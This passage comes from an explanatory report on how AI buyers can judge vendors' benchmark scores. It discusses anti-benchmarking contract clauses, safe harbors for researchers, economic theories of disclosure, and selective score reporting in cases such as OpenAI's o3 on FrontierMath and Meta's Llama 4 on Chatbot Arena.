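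A vendor can enforce a competing-use clause and still permit benchmarking. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools, Wired reported. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard industry practice. This is encouraging for testers, since few customers compete with Anthropic more directly than OpenAI does. But OpenAI also sells models that Anthropic may want to test, and a university has no similar access to offer in return.

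### Suspended researchers and the proposed safe harbors

The best account of how AI companies' terms affect researchers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), written by 23 specialists, mostly academics. It is mainly about safety research, including "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The paper reports cases in which Anthropic, Inflection, Midjourney and OpenAI suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often.

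The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the co-authors, had tested Midjourney with the writer Gary Marcus and reported that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. Southen was investigating copyright, not measuring quality, but the case shows how easily a vendor can obstruct an unwelcome test.

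A suspension can hurt a university laboratory more than an artist, because researchers often need the same account for unrelated projects. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, then copy whatever that person got away with. Some show their results only to close contacts, and others may choose milder tests than the subject calls for. These findings come from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common each reaction is. The sample also left out people who avoided the research altogether because of the terms, so it probably understates the deterrence.

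Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue or threaten researchers who work in good faith and follow the company's published rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any contract terms that forbade the research. The company would also have to give up the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, a right Anthropic and Meta kept at the time. A company could not promise protection from criminal prosecution, which is up to governments.

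The other promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account. A company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, so that it doesn't choose its own critics. A company unwilling to give up that control could instead offer suspended users a transparent appeal and restore the accounts of genuine researchers. This promise would help most testers more than the legal one, since vendors suspend accounts far more readily than they sue.

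OpenAI responded first, extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft. Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of the new protection were still unclear. As of March 2024, Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts.

None of these three promises clearly covered an ordinary test of quality. A researcher who got OpenAI's model to reveal private data could call that vulnerability research, but a researcher who found that the model misread one in six claims letters could not easily do so. The proposal is broader. It would protect investigation into the "behavior of the AI system", which a court or an appeals panel could read to include accuracy.

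Its reporting rules are still written for researchers who have found a dangerous flaw. They require researchers to report a vulnerability promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company can fix it before anyone exploits it. Nobody can exploit a low accuracy score that way. If the same rules applied to benchmarks, the vendor could replace the model during those 90 days, and buyers would get results for a version they could no longer use.

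## What a vendor's silence tells a buyer

Because of contract bans and closed accounts, Harbour Mutual may find no independent score for a model it wants to buy, and sometimes the vendor has published nothing useful either. Economists argue that, in the simplest case, buyers should assume the worst when a seller could prove its quality but says nothing. This argument is called unravelling, because buyers' suspicion of silence pushes all but the worst sellers to disclose their quality. It is much weaker under realistic assumptions, and it does not apply directly to vendors that ban benchmarks.

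### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie on the label, but may leave it vague or blank. If the seller writes "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with a blank label is empty.

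Suppose that the quality of vendors' language models runs evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If no vendor publishes a score, buyers expect the average, 50, so every vendor above 50 can get a better price by publishing. Once they do, the silent vendors run from 0 to 50 and buyers expect 25 from them. The vendors between 25 and 50 then publish too. As this repeats, the quality buyers expect from silent vendors falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and on towards 0.

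In general, if the best silent vendor has quality t, buyers expect t/2 from silence, and that vendor would gain t/2 by publishing. The gain disappears only when t is 0. Buyers can work through these rounds of publishing in advance, and a vendor that expects them to do so will publish straight away.

Grossman showed that buyers' suspicion is enough to make even a monopolist disclose everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withheld is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism."

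This result needs strong assumptions. Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Sellers know their own quality, can disclose it at no cost, and don't withhold it for strategic reasons involving competitors. Buyers all want the same thing, can rank it on a single scale, and will pay for more of it. They also know how quality varies across the market and draw the right conclusion from silence. Grossman's version also requires that sellers tell the truth and that outsiders can check what they say.

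### When publishing a score is costly

Suppose publishing reduces a vendor's payoff by the equivalent of 10 points of quality. A vendor of quality q then gets q − 10 if it publishes, and the quality buyers expect of silent vendors if it doesn't. Vendors below some threshold t stay silent, so buyers expect silent vendors to have quality t/2. A vendor at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − 10 = t/2, and t is 20.

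Vendors below 20 stay silent, and buyers should expect 10 from them. A vendor at 15 would keep only 5 after publishing, which is less than the 10 it gets by staying silent, while a vendor at 30 would keep 20 and so publishes.

The threshold is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 points nobody would publish, and buyers would learn nothing from silence. A large AI company can run a well-known benchmark cheaply, but a careful test on insurance claims could be a serious expense for a small company that sells to a few dozen insurers.

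Publishing results can also hurt a vendor in ways beyond the direct expense. Dranove and Jin describe an argument by Grubb (2007) that a seller with a good result today may fear having to publish again when its result is worse. A vendor that replaces its model every few months faces that risk at each release. They also describe a model by Board (2008) in which two competitors may both stay silent even though disclosure is free, because a clear comparison could force them to cut prices. If good vendors have such reasons to stay silent, Harbour should hold silence against a vendor less.

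### When the vendor may have no score to publish

A vendor may also be silent because it never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem with company managers, who may have private information such as an earnings forecast. If investors cannot tell whether a manager has no forecast or is hiding a bad one, managers with bad news can safely keep quiet.

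Suppose that half of all vendors have never run the test Harbour cares about and cannot prove that they haven't. Their average quality is 50. The other half know their scores and publish them only if they are above some threshold t. Out of 100 vendors, 50 have no result, and another 0.5t are hiding one, with an average quality of t/2. The average quality of all the silent vendors is

(50 × 50 + 0.5t × t/2) / (50 + 0.5t).

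This must equal t, because a vendor at the threshold gets the same price whether or not it publishes. The equation simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, which gives t = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. Buyers should expect about 41 from a silent vendor, only about nine points below the market average.

The answer changes with the share of vendors that have no result:

| Vendors with no result | Expected quality of a silent vendor | Share of silent vendors that are hiding a result |
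|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

Harbour should therefore first consider how likely the vendor is to have a score. A large developer has almost certainly run the most famous public benchmarks, so if it leaves one out, Harbour has good reason to suspect a poor result. It has probably never tested its model on letters to a small insurer, so Harbour can infer almost nothing from its silence about them. Harbour can also ask the vendor in writing whether it has run a particular test. A vendor with a bad result must then admit it, refuse to answer or lie, all of which are riskier than leaving a number off a web page.

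Some vendors may prefer not to know how badly their models perform. Dranove and Jin cite work by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) showing that a duty to disclose can discourage sellers from gathering information. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI vendor under a similar duty could skip the tests on which it expected to do badly.

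Later events sometimes reveal that a vendor was withholding a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered investors who learn bad news about a company from another source. If the managers then release information that is less bad than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, a vendor might answer an outsider's score of 60% with its own score of 70%. But the vendor could have run the benchmark overnight after seeing the outsider's score, so Harbour would need to know the date of the run before accusing it of concealment.

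### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Buyers can infer low quality from a seller's silence only if a good seller could prove its claims. Grossman contrasted a doctor's medical school and class rank, which a patient can verify, with the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A vendor's claim to have the most accurate model for insurers is also too vague to check.

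A precise score proves little if nobody can check it. A weak vendor could announce 90% as easily as a strong one, unless it feared a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. A vendor that bans outsiders from publishing benchmarks also makes its own scores less believable. If Harbour discovers in a private trial that the vendor's figure was too high, it can't warn the next insurer.

Grossman proposed that a warranty could indicate quality when buyers cannot verify it directly. Few car buyers can judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. In his model, buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty against breakdown. That conclusion holds only if the risk of failure depends entirely on the seller's quality. A language model's accuracy also depends on the customer's prompts and documents, so a good vendor could reasonably refuse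 to guarantee 90% accuracy to an insurer whose letters it has never seen. Harbour shouldn't treat that refusal as proof of a weak model.

More often, vendors publish some scores and leave out others. Milgrom analysed a salesman who reports only the most favourable facts because his customer can absorb only a few. The customer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Suppose a vendor has run 40 tests of similar difficulty and shows its best ten, the lowest of which is 71%. Harbour should assume that the model scored 71% or less on the other 30. But Harbour seldom knows how many tests the vendor ran. Some omissions may also be innocent. A company that sells mainly to programmers, for example, may leave out a reading test because its customers don't care about it.

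### Why a ban differs from silence

An anti-benchmarking clause stops customers from publishing their results, which is different from a silent vendor withholding its own. A vendor with such a clause may still publish plenty of scores itself. It also writes the clause before those customers have tested anything, so it isn't necessarily hiding a result it has seen.

A clause banning benchmarks may have been copied from a template, as Cognition's and Luma AI's probably were. A strong vendor may also ban benchmarks because it fears careless or dishonest tests.

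Still, a strong vendor should lose more from a ban than a weak one, because it gives up favourable publicity from outside testers. So it is reasonable to expect weak vendors to use bans somewhat more often. Harbour can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much to conclude from that difference.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of vendors are weak, and that 60% of weak vendors and 40% of strong ones use a ban. Out of 1,000 vendors, 300 are weak, and 180 of those use a ban. Of the 700 strong vendors, 280 use one. Harbour would find a ban in 460 contracts, and 180 of them, or 39%, would belong to weak vendors. Finding a ban raises the chance that a vendor is weak from 30% to 39%, so Harbour should be a little more careful, but the vendor is still more likely to be strong.

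The result depends on how much more often weak vendors use the clause. If weak and strong vendors used it equally often because they copied the same template, the chance that the vendor is weak would stay at 30%. If only 5% of strong vendors used a ban, that chance would rise to 84%. The surveys of AI contracts did not count benchmarking bans or compare the quality of the vendors that use them, so Harbour has no good basis for choosing between these figures.

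A buyer can get better evidence by asking for permission to publish test results. A vendor may have copied its ban from a template, but it has to make a fresh decision about a specific request, and a strong vendor has good reason to agree to a sound test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the weak vendors with a ban refuse and 40% of the strong ones do. Then 144 weak vendors and 112 strong ones refuse, so a refusal raises the chance that a vendor is weak from 39% to 56%. Withdrawing from a test, as LexisNexis did from a published comparison of legal research tools, is also a specific decision and can't be explained by copied contract language.

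Bans also make it harder for buyers to judge a vendor that stays silent. Without them, Harbour could use outside testers' results to roughly estimate how many vendors are weak. If enough vendors ban publication, Harbour has to guess the 30% at the start of the calculation too.

### How people respond to missing information

Real buyers are often more trusting than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could choose to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The experimenters also asked the players about their beliefs so they could compare what senders expected with what receivers did.

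Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A language model buyer gets very little such feedback. Harbour may choose a model once a year, and it will probably never learn what scores the vendors it considered withheld.

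Trusting buyers lead more vendors to stay silent. In the earlier example, with quality scored from 0 to 100 and free disclosure, half of buyers might treat a silent vendor as average while the other half reason correctly. If a silent vendor receives the average of what the two groups would pay, the quality threshold below which vendors stay silent satisfies t = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2, which gives t ≈ 33. About a third of vendors therefore stay silent. Their average quality is about 17, so the trusting buyers overestimate them by about 33 points on average.

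Sales of salad dressing in the United States suggest that the same thing happens outside the laboratory. Before a law required nutrition labels, many producers of high-fat dressings did not disclose the fat content, according to a study by Mathios (2000) that Dranove and Jin review. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels were required, so at least some customers had not been assuming the worst. This case is particularly hard for the theory to explain because fat is cheap to measure and the label is easy to check.

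Evidence from American health insurers shows that cost is often not the main reason for silence. Jin (2005) studied health maintenance organizations, which provide care through their own networks of doctors, and found that only about half voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national accreditation body. Some had already reported their data to that body but told it not to publish the results under their names. In later work with Sorensen, Jin found that plans that allowed publication were better on average than those that refused, but the two groups overlapped in quality. A buyer who assumed every silent plan was worse than every open one would have turned down some good plans.

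A published rating doesn't guarantee quality either. Edelman (2006), also in Dranove and Jin's review, found that websites with a trust certificate from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman blamed the company for issuing certificates without much checking. AI vendors' own scores can similarly mislead buyers when nobody verifies them.

Buyers may also ignore good information, which reduces the reward for disclosing it. When the US government published ratings of health plans, Jin and Sorensen estimated that only 0.7% of retired federal employees changed plans because of them. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 averaged over everyone. A vendor that expects so few customers to respond has little reason to publish even a fairly good score.

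In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on delegating decisions to AI systems. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. The researchers varied the number of poor systems and what participants could see about quality. Some participants saw nothing, and others saw each system's accuracy but not its data quality score. A final group saw both scores but faced many poor systems.

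Without any information, participants used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Showing them the accuracy scores didn't make them delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems. This benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though it shrank when poor systems dominated. Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and they earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating to such systems.

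The researchers decided which scores participants saw, so a missing score was no evidence that a system was bad. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how people interpret a vendor's choice to stay silent, but it is a fairly good model of a market where every vendor bans benchmarks. It suggests that buyers in such a market would benefit considerably from even one honest accuracy score, though Harbour has difficulty finding one.

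### What AI companies leave out

AI companies publish a lot of scores but much less about how they got them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points of disclosure, from training data to the effects of the finished product. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may have come from revising the criteria and adding companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

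The index is a poor guide to the quality of a company's models. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle and xAI scored 14. A buyer who applied the unravelling argument to these scores would have to conclude that IBM's models were far better than those of the other four companies, but few people who have used them would agree. Wan and colleagues found that effort affected scores considerably and that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored much higher, so a low score may mean only that a company put little effort into disclosure.

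The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. That would fit the theory if business customers ask harder questions and are quicker to distrust a vendor that doesn't answer, though the index can't show whether that is why they scored highest.

Most of the companies disclose how their models performed on capability tests, but Wan and colleagues found that they often explain little about their methods and give too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which a buyer would need to know to judge contamination.

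If unravelling worked here, the company with the least overlap would publish its figure first and the others would have to follow. At least two of the assumptions fail. Outsiders would have to take the figure on trust, and many buyers don't know to ask for it. Some companies may not have measured the overlap at all. Since no company has adequately disclosed it, Harbour can't use this silence to choose between them, but it has a reason to give less weight to all their scores on public benchmarks.

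## Vendors' own scores and what happened when others checked them

A vendor can run a genuine test, report the result correctly and still give Harbour Mutual too high an opinion of its model. The usual cause is selective reporting, which means publishing only the tests, settings or model versions that scored well. Vendors sometimes disclose these choices in a footnote or in the wording of an announcement, so a careful reader can catch some of them. Outside testers have caught others by repeating the test, and have sometimes found that the vendor's figure was right.

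### How an accurate score can mislead

Some benchmarks are too easy to be informative. Paxton AI, which sells legal software, announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, point out that the test asked only whether one court case explicitly overruled another. Even a simple program that ignores word order gets nearly every question right. Benchmarks for the same task can also differ in difficulty, which may be why Thomson Reuters measured a 10% error rate for a legal research tool and academics measured 33%.

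A vendor can rarely make a weak model look like a leader just by picking favorable tests, because different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between them, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the choice of tests can easily decide which of two models of similar quality comes out ahead.

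The prompt can also change a model's score. Google once used an unusual prompting technique to raise a Gemini model's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and announced that Gemini had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Guha and colleagues, GPT-4 scored higher under standard conditions.

Vendors may also give the model several attempts at each question. Suppose a model reads a badly scanned letter correctly 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. If the vendor makes five attempts and counts the letter as correct when any of them is right, the model passes 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). Harbour couldn't achieve that rate, because it wouldn't know which of the five answers was right. If the vendor requires at least three of the five to be right, the pass rate is 68%. Harbour could match that by taking a majority vote, but it would pay for five attempts on every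 letter.

Many models can also work longer on a question before answering, which costs more and usually raises the score. A score from the most expensive setting doesn't show how well the model will score on the cheap setting that Harbour may plan to use.

Contamination can raise a score even if the vendor didn't intend it. If a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorized the answers to a tenth of the benchmark, it will score about 73%.

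### The best of ten versions

Developers often finish with several versions of a model and have to choose one. If they publish the winner's test score, it will usually be too high, even when every test was fair.

Suppose a vendor has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80% on claims letters, and tests each version once on a different set of 400 letters. The standard deviation of the scores is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so some versions will score about 78% and others about 82% by luck.

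Let p be the chance that one version scores below some level. The chance that all ten do is p¹⁰. The best score has an even chance of falling below that level when p¹⁰ = 0.5, which makes p about 0.933. On a normal curve, that level is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally much higher than usual. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the vendor can expect to publish a score about 3 points too high.

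| Equally good versions tested | Average lead of the best score, in standard deviations | Lead if the standard deviation is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

If the vendor tested its winner again on new letters, the expected score would fall back to 80%. A competitor with a true accuracy of 82% that ran a single test would appear worse about two times out of three.

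In practice the versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 2 points, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the winner would score about 4.4 points above the average version. Half of that lead would remain in a second test. Choosing the winner is therefore sensible, but the vendor should test it again before publishing a score.

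### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it created. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than a quarter of them, while the next best model had solved 2%. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Mark Chen of OpenAI said the company had reached that figure with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer.

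OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and Epoch AI published its own result two days later. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives Epoch AI's result as about 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more computing power. It may have had a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45, and if the later set contained all of those problems, solving only those 45 would have given a score of nearly 16%.

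The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested OpenAI's o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported both statements and noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

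Both scores may therefore have been accurate. But the December score that made the news apparently came from a system that customers could not buy, and anyone who expected 25% from the product would have been badly disappointed.

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch AI again suggested differences in scaffold, computing and problems as possible reasons. It also admitted, "We lack full insight into their methods," in a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

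OpenAI also had an unusual advantage on this benchmark. It had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

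### Llama 4 and private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers, LMArena, turn the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick. That ranked it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement used that phrase, as a commenter on the blog thezvi pointed out, but many readers missed it.

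LMArena then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers people had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. If Llama 4 had been a closed hosted model, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta to supply the version it sold.

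Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the lead-up to Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. Vendors didn't have to publish the scores of variants they rejected, so they could test many and publish only the best score. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately.

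To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a vendor exploits this noise when it publishes the best of many scores. The copies' margins were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

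LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That fits the same formula with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is lower because more votes make each score less noisy. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, but they report about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena says they chose the spread in that simulation arbitrarily. Even a gain of 50 points from twenty variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far above the noise in Singh and colleagues' own trial, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between variants.

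LMArena also argues that the bias fades as new users vote on the chosen model, which has the same effect as testing the winner again. For vendors that had tested more than ten models at once, it promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. It says that every developer could run private tests and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

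New votes correct the winner's score but don't reveal how the other variants did. Willison thought LMArena had missed this point in its first reply, and that the hidden scores would help people judge how well a vendor builds models.

Luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. A bias of 20 points seems too small to cause such a large drop, and Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

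### When the check agrees, and when the check is wrong

In October 2024, Anthropic claimed that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

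Xiaomi reported 83.7% for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis got 83.5% on the same benchmark. The 0.2-point gap is well within measurement noise, so the check supports Xiaomi's figure.

Reporters have little reason to write about a score that an outsider confirmed, so the famous cases make vendors' figures seem to fail more often than they do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a better sample, drawn from about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same measurement, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

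This high rate of disagreement doesn't show how often vendors exaggerate, because some of the comparisons may be between two outsiders, and Reuel and colleagues don't report whether vendors' scores were usually the higher ones. Their 5% threshold also ignores random variation, which can be larger than that on a small test. Harbour will find no comparison for most scores, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection had scores from only one party.

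Independent tests can also be faulty. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grading program had rejected correct answers from five configurations of OpenAI's models on one FrontierMath problem. It had also marked 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers as wrong because Google's servers kept returning errors. If Gemini had answered those at its usual rate, its score of 38% would have been a little over one point higher. That June, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Anyone who had used a FrontierMath score to judge a vendor's honesty had therefore relied on a partly faulty test.

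These mistakes came to light because Epoch AI published them. A vendor can correct its private tests without telling anyone.

### What a vendor's table shows by itself

Harbour will often have only the table of scores in a vendor's announcement. It can learn something from which benchmarks are missing, but vendors omit so many that a single omission means little. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, and found only 10.3% of the possible scores. Some were missing because the benchmark didn't exist when the vendor released the model.

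It is more suspicious when a vendor drops a benchmark that it reported for its last model. Harbour can find dropped benchmarks by comparing the announcements for the two models. Even then, the vendor may have dropped the test because every good model now scores near 100%.

A long table of scores may also contain less evidence than it appears to. Lin and Lin point out that MMStar, a test of how well models understand images, takes 345 of its 1,500 questions from an earlier test, MathVista. A vendor that reports good scores on both is partly counting the same success twice.

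Next Harbour should check the footnotes for the test settings, such as the number of attempts, the amount of computing used and the exact name of the version tested. A version labelled "experimental" or "preview" may differ from the product on sale. Often, few of these settings are published. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs of model and benchmark with scores from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' contained none, though some developers may have published settings that never reached the study's database.

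Few tables include error bars. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarizes a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. A half-point lead may be worthless as evidence that one model is better, especially near the top of the scale. Lin and Lin looked at 32 comparisons on mathematics tests in which both models got at least 95% and one led by a single answer. When they used a second batch of the same models' answers to the same questions, the order reversed in eight.

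The vendor also chooses which competitors to include in its table. An early version of Meta's largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several tests, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. On those tests it lost to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A table using either list would be accurate, but the two tables would give opposite impressions of Behemoth. Harbour should check the release date of every model in the table and look for the newest one from each major competitor. An older or smaller rival can be a fair choice if it costs about the same, but the vendor should say so.

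Finally, Harbour should find out where the rivals' scores came from. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used AI models to code a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight of the developers had rerun the competing models under a single set-up, and 22 had copied competitors' scores from elsewhere. When scores are copied, the two numbers in a row may come from different tests. This doesn't always favour the vendor, because a competitor's own figure probably comes from its best settings. Eight of the reports included third-party results, which would be the first thing for Harbour to look for. Türkoğlu did not study hosted closed models, so their vendors may do better or worse.

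### How far practitioners believe published scores

People who work with models seem to use benchmark scores mainly to narrow down which models to consider. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy for *More than Marketing* (2024). All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good one was to get it accepted. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

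Academics were the most willing to accept a better score as success, since they needed one to publish. People who built products wanted more evidence. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark, and another interviewee got nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a product because of one. The product builders mostly worried that public tests had too little to do with what their users would ask, which would be a problem even if every vendor reported its scores accurately.

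In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) found that eight computer science researchers discounted vendors' claims and doubted public rankings, yet still used the rankings as a rough guide. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena, to fixed tests. Human votes are a sensible defence against contamination, but they offer little protection against a vendor that tunes a special version of its model to please voters.

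Both studies are small, and neither focused on people who buy software for a company like Harbour. Hardy and colleagues found some of their interviewees through earlier interviewees, and six of Sadeghi's eight participants were students. The interviews can show how people reason about scores, but not what share of buyers believe them.

Seven of the eight researchers in the later study relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and one said 90% of choices were made that way. Unlike a vendor, a colleague has no product to sell. But a recommendation seldom comes with the prompt, the settings or the number of cases behind it, and an anti-benchmarking clause may forbid the colleague from sharing any figures.

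## Legal research tools: independent tests where access was refused

Epoch AI could check OpenAI's scores because OpenAI was selling access to the models. Academics who wanted to check legal research companies' claims in 2024 faced more restrictions. One company refused them access to its main product, and another's contract forbade them to automate the test. They published their results anyway, and the dispute that followed is unusually well documented.

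### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal research. In late 2023 both launched tools that answer lawyers' questions in prose, with citations. Lawyers had reason to be wary, because a New York court had already punished one for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, an error usually called "hallucination".

Vendors of legal research tools said they had dealt with hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said the company avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* and found that none of the companies had published clear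 evidence for them.

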